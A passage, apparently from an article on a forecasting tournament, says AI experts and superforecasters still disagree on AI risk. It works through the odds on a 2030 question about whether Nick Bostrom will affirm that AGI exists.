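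The groups show the least sign of converging on risk. The tournament's accuracy scores gave neither camp a reason to defer to the other, and the November revisions were about dates. People who move their dates earlier may worry more because society has less time to prepare, but the 2026 panel suggests that they won't all be equally worried.

The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favor the experts by nine to one, but a no would favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, so it would barely distinguish the two groups.
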